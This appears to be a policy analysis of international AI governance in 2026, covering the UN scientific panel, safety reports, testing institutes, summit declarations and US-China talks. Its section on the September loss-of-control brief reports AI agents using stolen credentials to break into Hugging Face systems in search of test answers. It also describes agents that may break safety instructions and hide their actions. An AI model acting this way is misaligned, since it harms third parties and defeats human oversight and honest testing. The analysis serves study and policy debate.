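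The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma" that bears on the idea of establishing facts before rules. Policymakers need evidence to act, but by the time it exists they may be too late. This is a stronger objection to waiting for scientists to agree than to having a panel, because governments could decide in advance what they will do if the evidence reaches a certain point, and they would then need somebody credible to tell them that it had.

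Tucker and colleagues, one of whom sat on the advisory body that recommended the panel, make three criticisms of the report's method:

- The panel's job is to document disagreement as well as consensus, yet it presents a "broad consensus" and notes only that no member need endorse every point. This criticism seems right. A reader cannot tell which of the findings divided the 40 members, or how.
- The panel warns against relying on developers' tests and then relies on evidence from developers or people close to them. This is only partly fair. One of their examples, the estimate that the length of software tasks agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, appears to rest on work by METR, which is not a developer. And independent evidence is scarce, which is the panel's own point. It could still have labelled each claim by its origin.
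- The panel gives frontier models and catastrophic risk more room than the everyday harms of existing systems, without explaining how it ranked them. Readers can't tell whether the ranking reflects the evidence or the interests of its best-known members.

### What governments did with it in Geneva

The panel presented the report on 6 July, at the opening of the first Global Dialogue. Every UN member could attend the two-day meeting, and 163 sent delegations. More than 60 ministers came, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

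Ressa and Bengio declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Guterres, however, urged governments to act. "We can no longer say we did not know," he said at the launch, and UN News (2026) reported his message to governments as "do not wait". In Geneva he called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them. It is reasonable for scientists to supply findings and a politician to draw conclusions from them, but a government that already distrusts the UN has little reason to distinguish between the two roles. The United States had treated the panel and the Dialogue as a single overreach from the start.

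The EU's delegate said a credible, independent scientific baseline was needed, while the White House adviser sent by the United States talked about adoption and economic growth. In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

The Dialogue in Geneva produced a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, but no text negotiated by governments. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw emerging convergence: AI's promise for development if countries build capacity, the need to close divides in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and international cooperation. The panel's evidence on concentration closely fits the first two areas,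 but none of the four is its central warning that safeguards are falling behind.

Governments did not necessarily ignore the warning, because a list of convergences leaves out whatever they dispute. Still, the panel seems to have had most effect where it supported what governments already wanted. The panel also found that AI governance is fragmented, with more than 40 types of instrument, most of them voluntary and corporate. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) connects this finding with Geneva's main proposal, a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link existing initiatives and make their terms and incident reports compatible. Chatham House expects the proposal to help other countries work together but not to constrain the United States or China.

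The next Dialogue is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Tanner and colleagues note that its mandate covers no meetings after that one, although panel members serve until February 2029. Unless governments renew the mandate, the members will spend the last 21 months of their term writing reports for no particular negotiation, as GPAI did.

### The September brief on loss of control

The panel's first thematic brief dealt with a single incident. While OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity test on two of its models, AI agents used stolen or compromised credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for answers to the test, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

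*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a release by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI dated 21 September 2026, defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Researchers had long expected loss of control to require three conditions: a goal that differs from what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Bengio said that all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

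The panel gives two readings of the incident. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Which reading is correct matters for policy, because better-isolated test systems would do much to fix the first problem but might do little about the second once agents can plan around their safeguards. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Its account is more open about competing interpretations than the July report was.

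The brief appeared about two months after the incident became an issue, much faster than the IPCC could have produced one. To publish this quickly, the panel accepted less scrutiny. Oweke points out that briefs receive less scientific review than annual reports, and the panel released this one as an "advance unedited version" so that it would be ready when world leaders met in New York.

Guterres endorsed the brief the same day and invited AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it. Also that day, 22 countries led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister declared that AI must remain under human direction and control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Diplomats normally settle such declarations in advance, so the brief probably did more to support the declaration than to prompt it. The brief was also well timed because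 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to address the Security Council on AI later that week.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs an older assessment, the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned it at the first AI safety summit, in November 2023, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates between them. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition.

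Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, nations nominate the members of an expert advisory panel, which gives feedback on drafts. About 30 governments take part in this way, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The chair chooses the writers with advice from the secretariat, which recruits them. The United States supported the first edition of the report but withheld its support from the second.

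| | IPCC | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Two UN bodies | UN General Assembly | British government |
| Who chooses the authors | A bureau that governments elect | Secretary-General proposes, Assembly appoints | The chair |
| Governments' part in the text | Approve the summary line by line | None | Comment through their nominees |
| Pace | Six to seven years | Yearly, plus briefs | About yearly, plus updates |
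| Subject | Climate change | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI |

A British secretariat and a chair with the final say allow the work to move quickly. At a February 2026 session summarised by Digital Watch, Bengio named the rise of agents that run for long periods, hold credentials and use the internet as a key emerging risk, months before agents with those abilities got into Hugging Face. The drawbacks are that one government pays for the staff and that states that did not nominate anyone have no particular reason to accept the result.

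In a discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues, participants saw the Safety Report and the UN panel's report converging on the same risks. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two bodies share a chair and review much of the same research. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report for one of its most important claims, that assurance of a model's safety largely depends on the developer's goodwill.

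### The network of testing institutes

Scientific panels review evidence produced by others. Several governments have set up institutes to produce such evidence by testing AI models themselves. In November 2024, ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Two leading institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The network's new name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in. It also accurately describes the work, which is mostly about measurement methods.

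By mid-2025 the network had run three joint tests. In the first, American, British and Singaporean staff tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in method could change the results. The second covered several languages, and the third was on AI agents, including whether they leak sensitive information or help with fraud and cyberattacks. Joint tests are useful because a government without a strong institute can rely on another country's test only if it knows that the result does not depend on who ran it.

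Anyone could download Llama 3.1, but the strongest models are mostly closed, and access to them depends on national agreements that the network does not control. Tanner and colleagues report that CAISI has agreements to test models before release with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, dating from May 2026, and older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Kenya gets no comparable access through its membership. China is not a member, so a large part of frontier development is outside the network.

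The network has no permanent secretariat, and Britain coordinates its work. This arrangement avoids the rivalry over mandates that Oweke describes at the UN. But, as in the G7, nobody's job depends on the network's survival, so a change of priorities in London or Washington could leave it idle. The UN panel calls the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic", which is a fair description of a network that published three exercises in its first year and has no staff of its own.

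### Who should do what

The OECD anticipated the overlap before the UN panel existed. The UN's advisory body on AI had asked for comments, due by the end of March 2024, on a list of 15 functions that international governance of AI might need. The OECD's Working Party on AI Governance and its Secretariat wrote the reply, and the working party considered it at two meetings, so governments had seen it.

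In general terms the OECD credited the UN with "undisputed expertise" in capacity-building, AI for social benefit and human rights law. It described its own main function as expert analysis and the sharing of good practice, in cooperation with business. The details are less evenly divided:

| Function | What the OECD offered |
|---|---|
| Reviewing national AI policies | Extend its own policy database to the remaining UN members, possibly under a joint brand |
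| Looking ahead for cross-border risks | Add a UN representative to its expert group on AI futures |
| Classifying risks | Joint workshops, building on existing OECD work |
| Spreading access to AI's benefits | Mainly the UN's field, with OECD studies to draw on |
| Building governments' capacity | Joint advice, which could use the OECD's catalogue of tools |
| Sharing information on incidents | A joint second version of its incidents monitor |
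| Verifying compliance | Its process for comparing certification schemes with OECD guidance |

The OECD had something to contribute under all 15 headings and left only access to benefits largely to the UN. In most of the joint projects, the OECD would supply the tool and the UN would bring in countries outside the OECD. The OECD may have replied this way to protect its territory, or because it had already built the tools. Its policy database was already running, and a rival UN database would have meant sending the same questionnaire to the same officials twice.

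The OECD told the UN that it would be "critical to ensure complementarity" with the International AI Safety Report when looking ahead for cross-border risks. The General Assembly nevertheless created a panel whose subject overlaps with the report's, so the panel is still accused of duplication. The panel responds that other assessments have a limited geographical mandate, cover single sectors or lack continuity, and that it is the UN's only standing body that regularly assesses AI.

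That answer is stronger on membership than on substance. The Safety Report has the backing of about 30 governments, while 117 voted for the UN panel's members, many of whom come from countries that earlier forums had left out. But both bodies review the same literature on frontier models. A second review does little harm in itself, and comparing the two might reveal mistakes in either. However, donors' money is scarce, and so is the time of the few scientists whom governments trust, as Bengio's two chairmanships suggest.

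So far the UN panel has drawn on the OECD's work more than it has competed with it. Its July report cites the OECD's incidents monitor and AI index. Relying on the OECD will be harder for one of the panel's planned briefs, on whether AI governance instruments work. The panel says evidence on this is thin, and the OECD, which has spent years cataloguing those instruments, has mostly recorded what governments and companies say they are doing.

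## What happens when members disagree over the oversight of frontier models

Scientific panels and testing institutes can give governments evidence about frontier models, but governments still have to agree on what to do with it. They disagree about who should test the models, who should see the results, whether anyone may stop a release, and which forum should decide. A government's view on one of these questions does not reliably predict its view on the others.

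Developers know their models best and control access to them, but they profit from releasing them. A national institute has less reason to overlook a fault, though it may be lenient with companies from its own country. An international team would be less prone to that bias, but the developer's government would have to let foreigners examine technology it treats as a strategic asset.

Test results can be dangerous. A detailed account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen would be useful to anyone with the same aim, so even strong supporters of outside testing want to limit who reads it. But a government that never sees the results has to rely on what the developer or another state tells it.

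The power to stop a release is especially contentious because a mistake either way can do harm. Blocking a safe model delays its benefits to the public and may let a foreign rival catch up. But officials who allow a dangerous release may be unable to recall the model, particularly if the developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters that people need to run their own copy.

The choice of forum determines who can block a decision. China has no seat in the G7, so it cannot block decisions there. The United States and China can each veto a resolution of the UN Security Council, whose decisions can bind every UN member. In the General Assembly, developing countries can outvote both, but the Assembly can only make recommendations. Bilateral talks between the United States and China exclude all other countries.

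### Where the main governments stand

The United States objects to international control of AI more than to oversight itself. In a speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump said that the country "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He said that America was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, and that he would not stifle a technology he considered bigger than the Industrial Revolution. But he promised that the Department of Justice would watch it closely.

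His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the case less bluntly at the Security Council the next day. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, as quoted in The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted governments to build their own expertise and use international meetings to share good practice. At a summit in New Delhi in February, he had said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and urged other countries to build their AI on American technology, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026).

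Part of this argument is sound. Most governments lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, as the UN panel itself found, and a body of 193 states would struggle to keep up with models that change every few months. But it is a much weaker argument against sharing access and test results, since other governments can hardly learn to understand the best models if only American agencies may examine them. The United States also has a commercial reason to want other countries to buy its technology without jointly regulating it.

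China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that China wanted a global framework based on consensus as soon as possible, according to Digi24. China already regulates algorithms and training data at home, and its leader, Xi Jinping, says that AI must stay under human control. Working through the UN also serves China's interests, because a consensus there would need its agreement, whereas the United States can form groups that exclude it. Fu's position commits China to little until the framework specifies whether foreign testers could examine models from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

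The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, and lets the European Commission test a model itself and order it off the EU market. Similar international rules would spare European companies from competing with less regulated ones. In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) describes the EU's approach as putting ethics first, although the EU moved in November 2025 to delay parts of the Act. France, home to the frontier developer Mistral, also wants an international framework.

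Britain puts more weight on security and technical testing. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that governments could not leave it to technology companies to protect the public, and said that Britain would put AI at the centre of its 2027 G20 presidency.

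Japan prefers voluntary reporting through the Hiroshima Process. In October its communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, offered to cooperate with other G7 countries and the OECD on risk assessment and information sharing. He also wanted to spread the G7's approach through the process's Friends Group, which has 69 countries and the EU as members. As 春夏冬 points out, Japan gains when governments build on existing work, because it can bring a framework it already helps to run. A new organisation would reopen the question of who leads.

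India wants wide access to AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, its prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for open-source applications, whose code anyone can download and change, according to Aktuálně.cz. India belongs to the bloc of 134 developing countries, which mostly gives priority to computing power, skills and a say in the rules. The bloc prefers the UN, where each of its members has a vote. Digital inequality was a theme when the Security Council debated AI in September 2025, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. A country with no frontier developer and few engineers has little use for a right to inspect models unless it also gets help inspecting them.

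### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France convened the Security Council meeting on AI the same week as Trump's speech. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* argued that the subject was clearly within the Council's mandate, because interacting algorithms might one day start a war. The Council had discussed AI in each of the previous three years, but never with so many of the people who build it.

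Some speakers at a UN meeting asked for more international oversight than the American government was willing to accept. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for warning others about new threats. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models. Yoshua Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the UN panel, called for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one.

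Most of this concerns testing and who learns the results. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, which puts a duty on companies but gives governments no power to stop development. Companies would also benefit from a common test, because it would save them from satisfying a different regulator in each country and would apply to their rivals too.

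Kratsios repeated the American position at the same meeting, and several former officials doubted that the others could achieve much without the United States. James Lewis, who worked on cybersecurity at the State Department, said that those who produce 90 per cent of AI did not want to get involved. His remark was unfair to China, which had just asked for a framework, but he had a point about the United States, where most of the leading companies are based.

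### A toy model of consensus

Governments that disagree this much can still adopt texts together. A toy model shows why such texts tend to be weak. The preferences in it are invented, and only the figures for computing power are real.

Suppose oversight runs from 0 (none) to 10 (compulsory outside tests and a power to stop releases), and the status quo is 2. Five members prefer levels of 3, 6, 8, 8 and 9. Each member judges a text only by its distance from the level that member prefers, and accepts it only if it is at least as close as the status quo.

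The member that prefers 3 is 1 point away from the status quo of 2, so it accepts anything from 2 to 4. The member that prefers 6 is 4 points away and accepts anything from 2 to 10, as do the remaining three. Only texts between 2 and 4 are acceptable to all five. The other four prefer the top of that range, so the negotiations end at 4, although the average preference is 6.8. Without the member that prefers 3, the other four could agree on 8, which they all prefer to the status quo.

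A stricter text is worth less if it covers little of the activity in question. The coverage figures here are the UN panel's estimates of computing power, as dpa-AFX reports them: 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. Let the United States be the member that prefers 3, and let the other four stand for the rest of the world. Multiplying each gain in oversight by its coverage gives these results:

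| Agreement | Gain × coverage | Weighted gain |
|---|---|---|
| All five at 4 | 2 × 100% | 2.0 |
| Four at 8, United States stays at 2 | 6 × 25% | 1.5 |
| Three at 8, United States and China stay at 2 | 6 × 10% | 0.6 |
| United States at 4, the other four at 8 | (2 × 75%) + (6 × 25%) | 3.0 |

The weak consensus scores higher than the strong agreement among four members. Even if the four raised their agreement to 10, they would only match the consensus, because 8 × 25 per cent is also 2.0. They would need more than a third of the world's computing power for an agreement at 8 to score higher.

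The last row matters for diplomacy because the model allows the four to sign the weak text with the United States and adopt a stricter one among themselves, which gives a better result than either text alone. A weak consensus does harm only if it replaces the stricter text, for example because officials have no time for both or because ministers announce that they have solved the problem.

The result is sensitive to the invented numbers. If the reluctant member preferred 2.5, consensus would stop at 3, for a weighted gain of 1.0, and the four would do better alone. A single scale from 0 to 10 also can't represent the disagreements described above, such as when a government wants strict tests but refuses to share the results.

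Coverage is harder to measure than the model implies. The location of supercomputers is only a rough guide to where companies develop frontier models, and an American company that sells in Europe has to follow European law there. The model also assumes that signing a text changes conduct, but a voluntary text at 8 that nobody follows is worth less than one at 4 that companies apply.

The benefits of oversight do not necessarily rise in proportion to its strictness. If oversight catches dangerous models only above level 5, for example, a consensus at level 4 achieves nothing, while four members with stricter oversight at least make their own quarter of the group safer. But if one untested model anywhere can cause a worldwide disaster, those four gain little from their strictness.

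Finally, the reluctant member in the model can only accept or reject. Real governments bluff, trade concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs, and sometimes accept a text they dislike because they don't want to stand alone. They can also refuse to sign while others go ahead, let the chair issue a statement, or take the subject to another forum.

### Refusal to sign: Paris, February 2025

The Paris summit ended with a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and Planet, which the United States and Britain did not sign. Aktuálně.cz counted 61 countries that signed, including China and India, while Kirton counted 62 countries, plus the EU and the African Union.

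A summit of this kind has no consensus rule, so a reluctant government can't block the text. France published the text with the signatures it had. In terms of the model, the signatories kept their preferred wording but didn't get the signature of the country with three-quarters of the computing power.

The Paris statement was non-binding and set up no outside testing of frontier models, so the United States can hardly have refused to sign it because of strict oversight. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech against regulation that would hold back AI developers and against ideological interference in how AI works. He objected to the direction of the text, and perhaps to words such as "inclusive" and "sustainable", as much as to anything it would have required.

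Britain refused the statement for nearly the opposite reason. A government spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The two allies' objections cannot be placed on a single scale of strictness, because Britain objected that the text left out hard questions, while its ally associated it with too much regulation.

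Both countries signed G7 texts on AI four months later, at the Kananaskis summit in Canada. Kirton counted 47 commitments in the leaders' statement on AI, of which eight (17 per cent) recognised any risks. At Charlevoix in 2018, where the G7's leaders first made commitments on AI, 21 out of 24 did. Trump was US president during both summits, so a change of president cannot explain the difference. Canada, which hosted both, deliberately moved the emphasis from AI's risks to its rewards.

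### Dilution: New Delhi, February 2026

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. China, Russia and all the G7 countries, including the United States and Britain, are on the list. Press counts differ because governments kept joining. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gave 86 countries and two organisations on the day of publication, and a later Indian count was 91 countries and organisations.

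Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister in charge, said the day before publication that there was a huge consensus and that "we are just trying to maximize the number" of endorsements, according to Common Dreams' *US Opposes AI Rules*. The United States signed, although Common Dreams had expected it to stay out because Kratsios had just rejected global governance.

The declaration has no provision that Kratsios would have needed to resist. It does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". In a paragraph headed "Secure and Trusted AI", signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation, and they welcome a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. They mostly "recognise" and "take note", and reach no agreement on who should test models, who should see the results or whether anyone may stop a release.

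The Leaders' Declaration from the AI Summit in India is vague enough for governments with opposite policies to sign it. The European Commission said it endorsed the declaration partly to strengthen global AI governance (*European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India*, 2026). The United States signed within days of rejecting global governance altogether.

The drafts don't show that India weakened the declaration to win the American signature. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) records that EU governments received a version on 10 February, nine days before the date of the declaration. The security paragraph in that version matches the final one word for word. The draft was already marked "revised", so negotiators may have removed stronger wording earlier. India may also have left such wording out from the start, because it expected American objections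 or because it cared more about access to AI. A record of the first draft would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence of dilution is better over a longer period. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration from the February 2026 summit had three times as many signatories but no longer mentioned the danger that had prompted the series. American policy had changed by then, but so had the hosts' priorities, so the United States does not deserve all the blame.

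Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) adds that the New Delhi programme was too broad. It covered nearly every AI-related topic, so supporters of stronger rules had difficulty forming a coalition around any of them. On this account, the host can weaken an outcome by setting the agenda, before negotiations on the text begin.

### The chair's statement: the G7 in October 2026

The G7 had agreed on joint texts on AI earlier in 2026. Its digital ministers adopted a declaration in Paris on 29 May (G7, 2026). In June the leaders promised closer coordination on the risks of advanced AI and discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. But when the digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss the security of frontier models, the meeting produced a statement by the French chair.

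The chair's statement is much more specific than the New Delhi declaration. It names unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and the malicious use of models for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release. The statement also records that G7 members need to coordinate on understanding risks and sharing information about incidents.

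The ministers' statement is cautiously worded. Ministers "discussed" measures for developers and were able to "consider" ways to coordinate better. One option was a high-level group to connect the G7's four separate channels for officials working on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs. Such a group could help if a model caused trouble in banks and power grids at the same time, but the ministers did not decide to create it. Testing would rely on existing institutes and voluntary cooperation with developers, and the statement does not give anyone the power to stop a release.

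In one sentence, the statement attributes to the French presidency alone the view that the opportunities and risks of frontier models are global by nature. This may point to a disagreement, since the chair could have attributed the view to all the members if they had shared it. The view leads naturally to the idea of global governance, which the United States rejects.

This is suggestive at best. 春夏冬 reports no objection from any member, and France may never have planned a joint text for a short online follow-up to the meetings in May and June. The October outcome had a weaker form than the May declaration, but nothing shows that a government forced the change. The outcome also resembles the trade-off between form and content that Guzman and Meyer describe, since a chair can mention loss of control in a summary without every government approving the phrase.

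### Another forum: the United States and China

The American government rejects global governance of AI but often negotiates about AI in smaller groups and on narrower subjects. In November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, to protect AI supply chains from theft, smuggling and economic pressure. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings (VOA, 2026). India, Japan and Britain evidently see no conflict between joining such a group and supporting wider cooperation elsewhere.

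The most important of the smaller forums is between the United States and China. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are almost the same except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, while the Chinese text uses "AI".

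An agreed communication line and known contacts are meant to keep a misunderstanding from turning into a crisis. If an AI agent built by an American company broke into a Chinese power company's network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the American government had ordered it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. The line and contacts would at least let an American official explain what had happened.

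The other side might not believe the explanation, since a government that really had ordered an attack would say the same thing. The channel would be more useful if each side could check some of what it hears, for instance through logs from the developer, but that would require openness that Trump has ruled out. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said after the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

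The September texts do not define "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the mechanism was not yet working by mid-November and that senior officials were still relying on direct contact. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the next round of talks to cover warnings and ways of testing advanced models before release.

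Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on the safety risks of AI, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026) reported that Trump refused worldwide regulation. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips.

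The toy model helps to explain why such a limited arrangement still attracts attention. The two countries together have 90 per cent of the computing power, so an agreement that raised oversight by one point in both would score 0.9, while one that raised it by six points everywhere else would score 0.6. The channel would raise oversight by less than a full point, however, because it would cover only reporting between governments. It would not require developers to tell their own governments about incidents.

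If an AI incident starts in California and spreads through servers in Singapore, other countries may never hear about it through a communication line between Washington and Beijing. That September, twenty-two other governments issued their own call for human control of AI without the United States or China.

### Whether weak texts keep channels open

Diplomats often defend weak agreements on the grounds that they keep officials in regular contact. Officials who meet regularly know whom to call, understand each other's vocabulary and can move quickly when politics changes. A government that walks out loses these contacts and may need years to rebuild them. On this view, the New Delhi agreement was worth having because it brought the United States back after the Paris summit, while the countries that want stronger agreements gave up almost nothing.

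*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two largest powers need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The argument is persuasive for an incident channel, because a hotline needs trained staff and routine contact, which officials can't improvise in an emergency. An agreement to set up such a channel does not have to be strict to be useful, because its purpose is to pass on information.

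The argument that these channels prepare the way for stronger rules is less persuasive for summit declarations. Leaders meet for two days, the host changes each time, and few of the officials who drafted one text return for the next. If the declarations were preparing the way for stronger rules, later texts should have become more demanding, but they became less demanding between Bletchley and New Delhi.

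The G7's record gives the defence some support. In 2025 its leaders issued a statement almost entirely about prosperity, and by October 2026 its ministers were discussing loss of control and measures before release. They could do so quickly because the meetings, the working groups and the OECD's support already existed. But AI agents had broken into real systems in the summer of 2026, which may also explain the change. The ministers would probably have wanted to meet after that, whatever their leaders had signed in 2025.

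Kirton also argues in defence that G7 governments do what they promise. He puts their average compliance with AI commitments at 92 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for all subjects, but the AI figure comes from only four commitments. One of them, on which members scored 100 per cent, was to "continue to explore ways" of advancing their work on AI and sharing research. A promise like that is hard to break, so a high score is weak evidence of how governments would treat a promise to let outsiders test a model.

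Weak texts also take up time, which their defenders tend to leave out. While a small foreign ministry works on a declaration, it can't work on common test methods or a definition of an incident. Governments can save time by keeping broad declarations short and giving the detailed work to a smaller group, as in the last row of the model. It is doubtful that the G7 can be that group in the near term, because the United States takes over its presidency in 2027 and will set the agenda.

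## How middle powers coordinate, and what leverage they have

Governments that want more oversight of frontier models than the United States will accept have begun to organise outside the G7. Most are middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China that have diplomatic, economic or technical influence. In the autumn of 2026, some of them issued two texts on frontier models within seven weeks. Their position was weak because few have a domestic frontier developer, and in June an American order had cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models.

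### Hard cases for the definition

Canada and South Korea easily fit the definition of a middle power. Britain is a less obvious fit because it has a veto on the UN Security Council, but in AI it is closer to Canada than to China. It has a strong public testing institute, but London's best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Britain also tends to stay close to the United States. When both countries refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* described a growing "Atlantic rift" over regulation, with Britain on the American side.

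India has more people than China and can bargain alone with either superpower, so it needs a coalition less than most countries do. The United Arab Emirates is small, but its money and energy attract AI companies. OpenAI's programme for partner countries offers people there nationwide access to a chatbot, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

The European Union is not a state, so it does not meet the definition of a middle power, but it has a larger market and stronger AI law than any state that does. It is better to treat the EU as a coalition that can already legislate. Counting both the EU and Germany would count some of the same influence twice.

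The definition also includes Russia, which shows no interest in joining these coalitions, and it sets no minimum level of power, so it leaves unclear whether Iceland or Moldova qualifies. A useful test for questions about leverage is whether a foreign government could cut a country off from the best models. Britain, India, the Emirates and every EU member are as exposed to this as Canada, however they rank in other respects.

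### Who does the staff work

At the United Nations, middle powers can gain influence by drafting resolutions. The President of the General Assembly appoints two ambassadors, usually one from a richer country and one from a poorer one, to lead the talks on a resolution. These co-facilitators consult the members, write a first draft and revise it until nobody objects or the text goes to a vote. Spain and Costa Rica did this for the resolution that created the UN's scientific panel. For a few months their diplomatic missions, helped by UN staff, acted much like a secretariat. Like a secretariat, they were constrained mainly by large members, because a draft those members disliked would not have won consensus.

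Japan runs the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, which it launched in May 2024 for countries outside the G7 that support the process. The group's 69 member countries take on no reporting duties of their own, which helps to explain why so many have joined.

A Norwegian delegation went to Tokyo for the Friends Group in March 2026, and Japan then initiated a follow-up event in Oslo on industrial AI, according to the Norwegian government's *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*. Norway has also used the Hiroshima AI Process to raise AI-enabled fraud, which the government's *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process* describes as a threat to public trust that no country can handle alone. Industrial AI and fraud are useful subjects, but they have little to do with who may inspect a frontier model. The group gives Japan many contacts, but its members gain little say over the companies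 that build the strongest systems.

Leaders can act faster through their own offices than through an international secretariat. On 16 September 2026, Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* reported that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was in close contact with his counterparts abroad after warnings from staff at AI companies. He said governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms manufacturers had announced that they were losing control of their products. Five days later, he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a statement with 20 other leaders, sooner than any secretariat could have cleared a text with its members.

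The network of national safety institutes is the most technical of these links. It grew out of a statement of intent that governments signed in Seoul in May 2024. The institutes' staff do its work, and Britain coordinates. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, observed that specialists still disagreed about what counted as a "frontier" model or as red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. Chatham House points out that the network is "not designed for political action". Its members can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability, but they have no authority to decide what a government should do about the result.

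### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Støre and Stubb launched a statement called the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. Two of the 22 are from Finland, which is one reason press counts of the countries vary.

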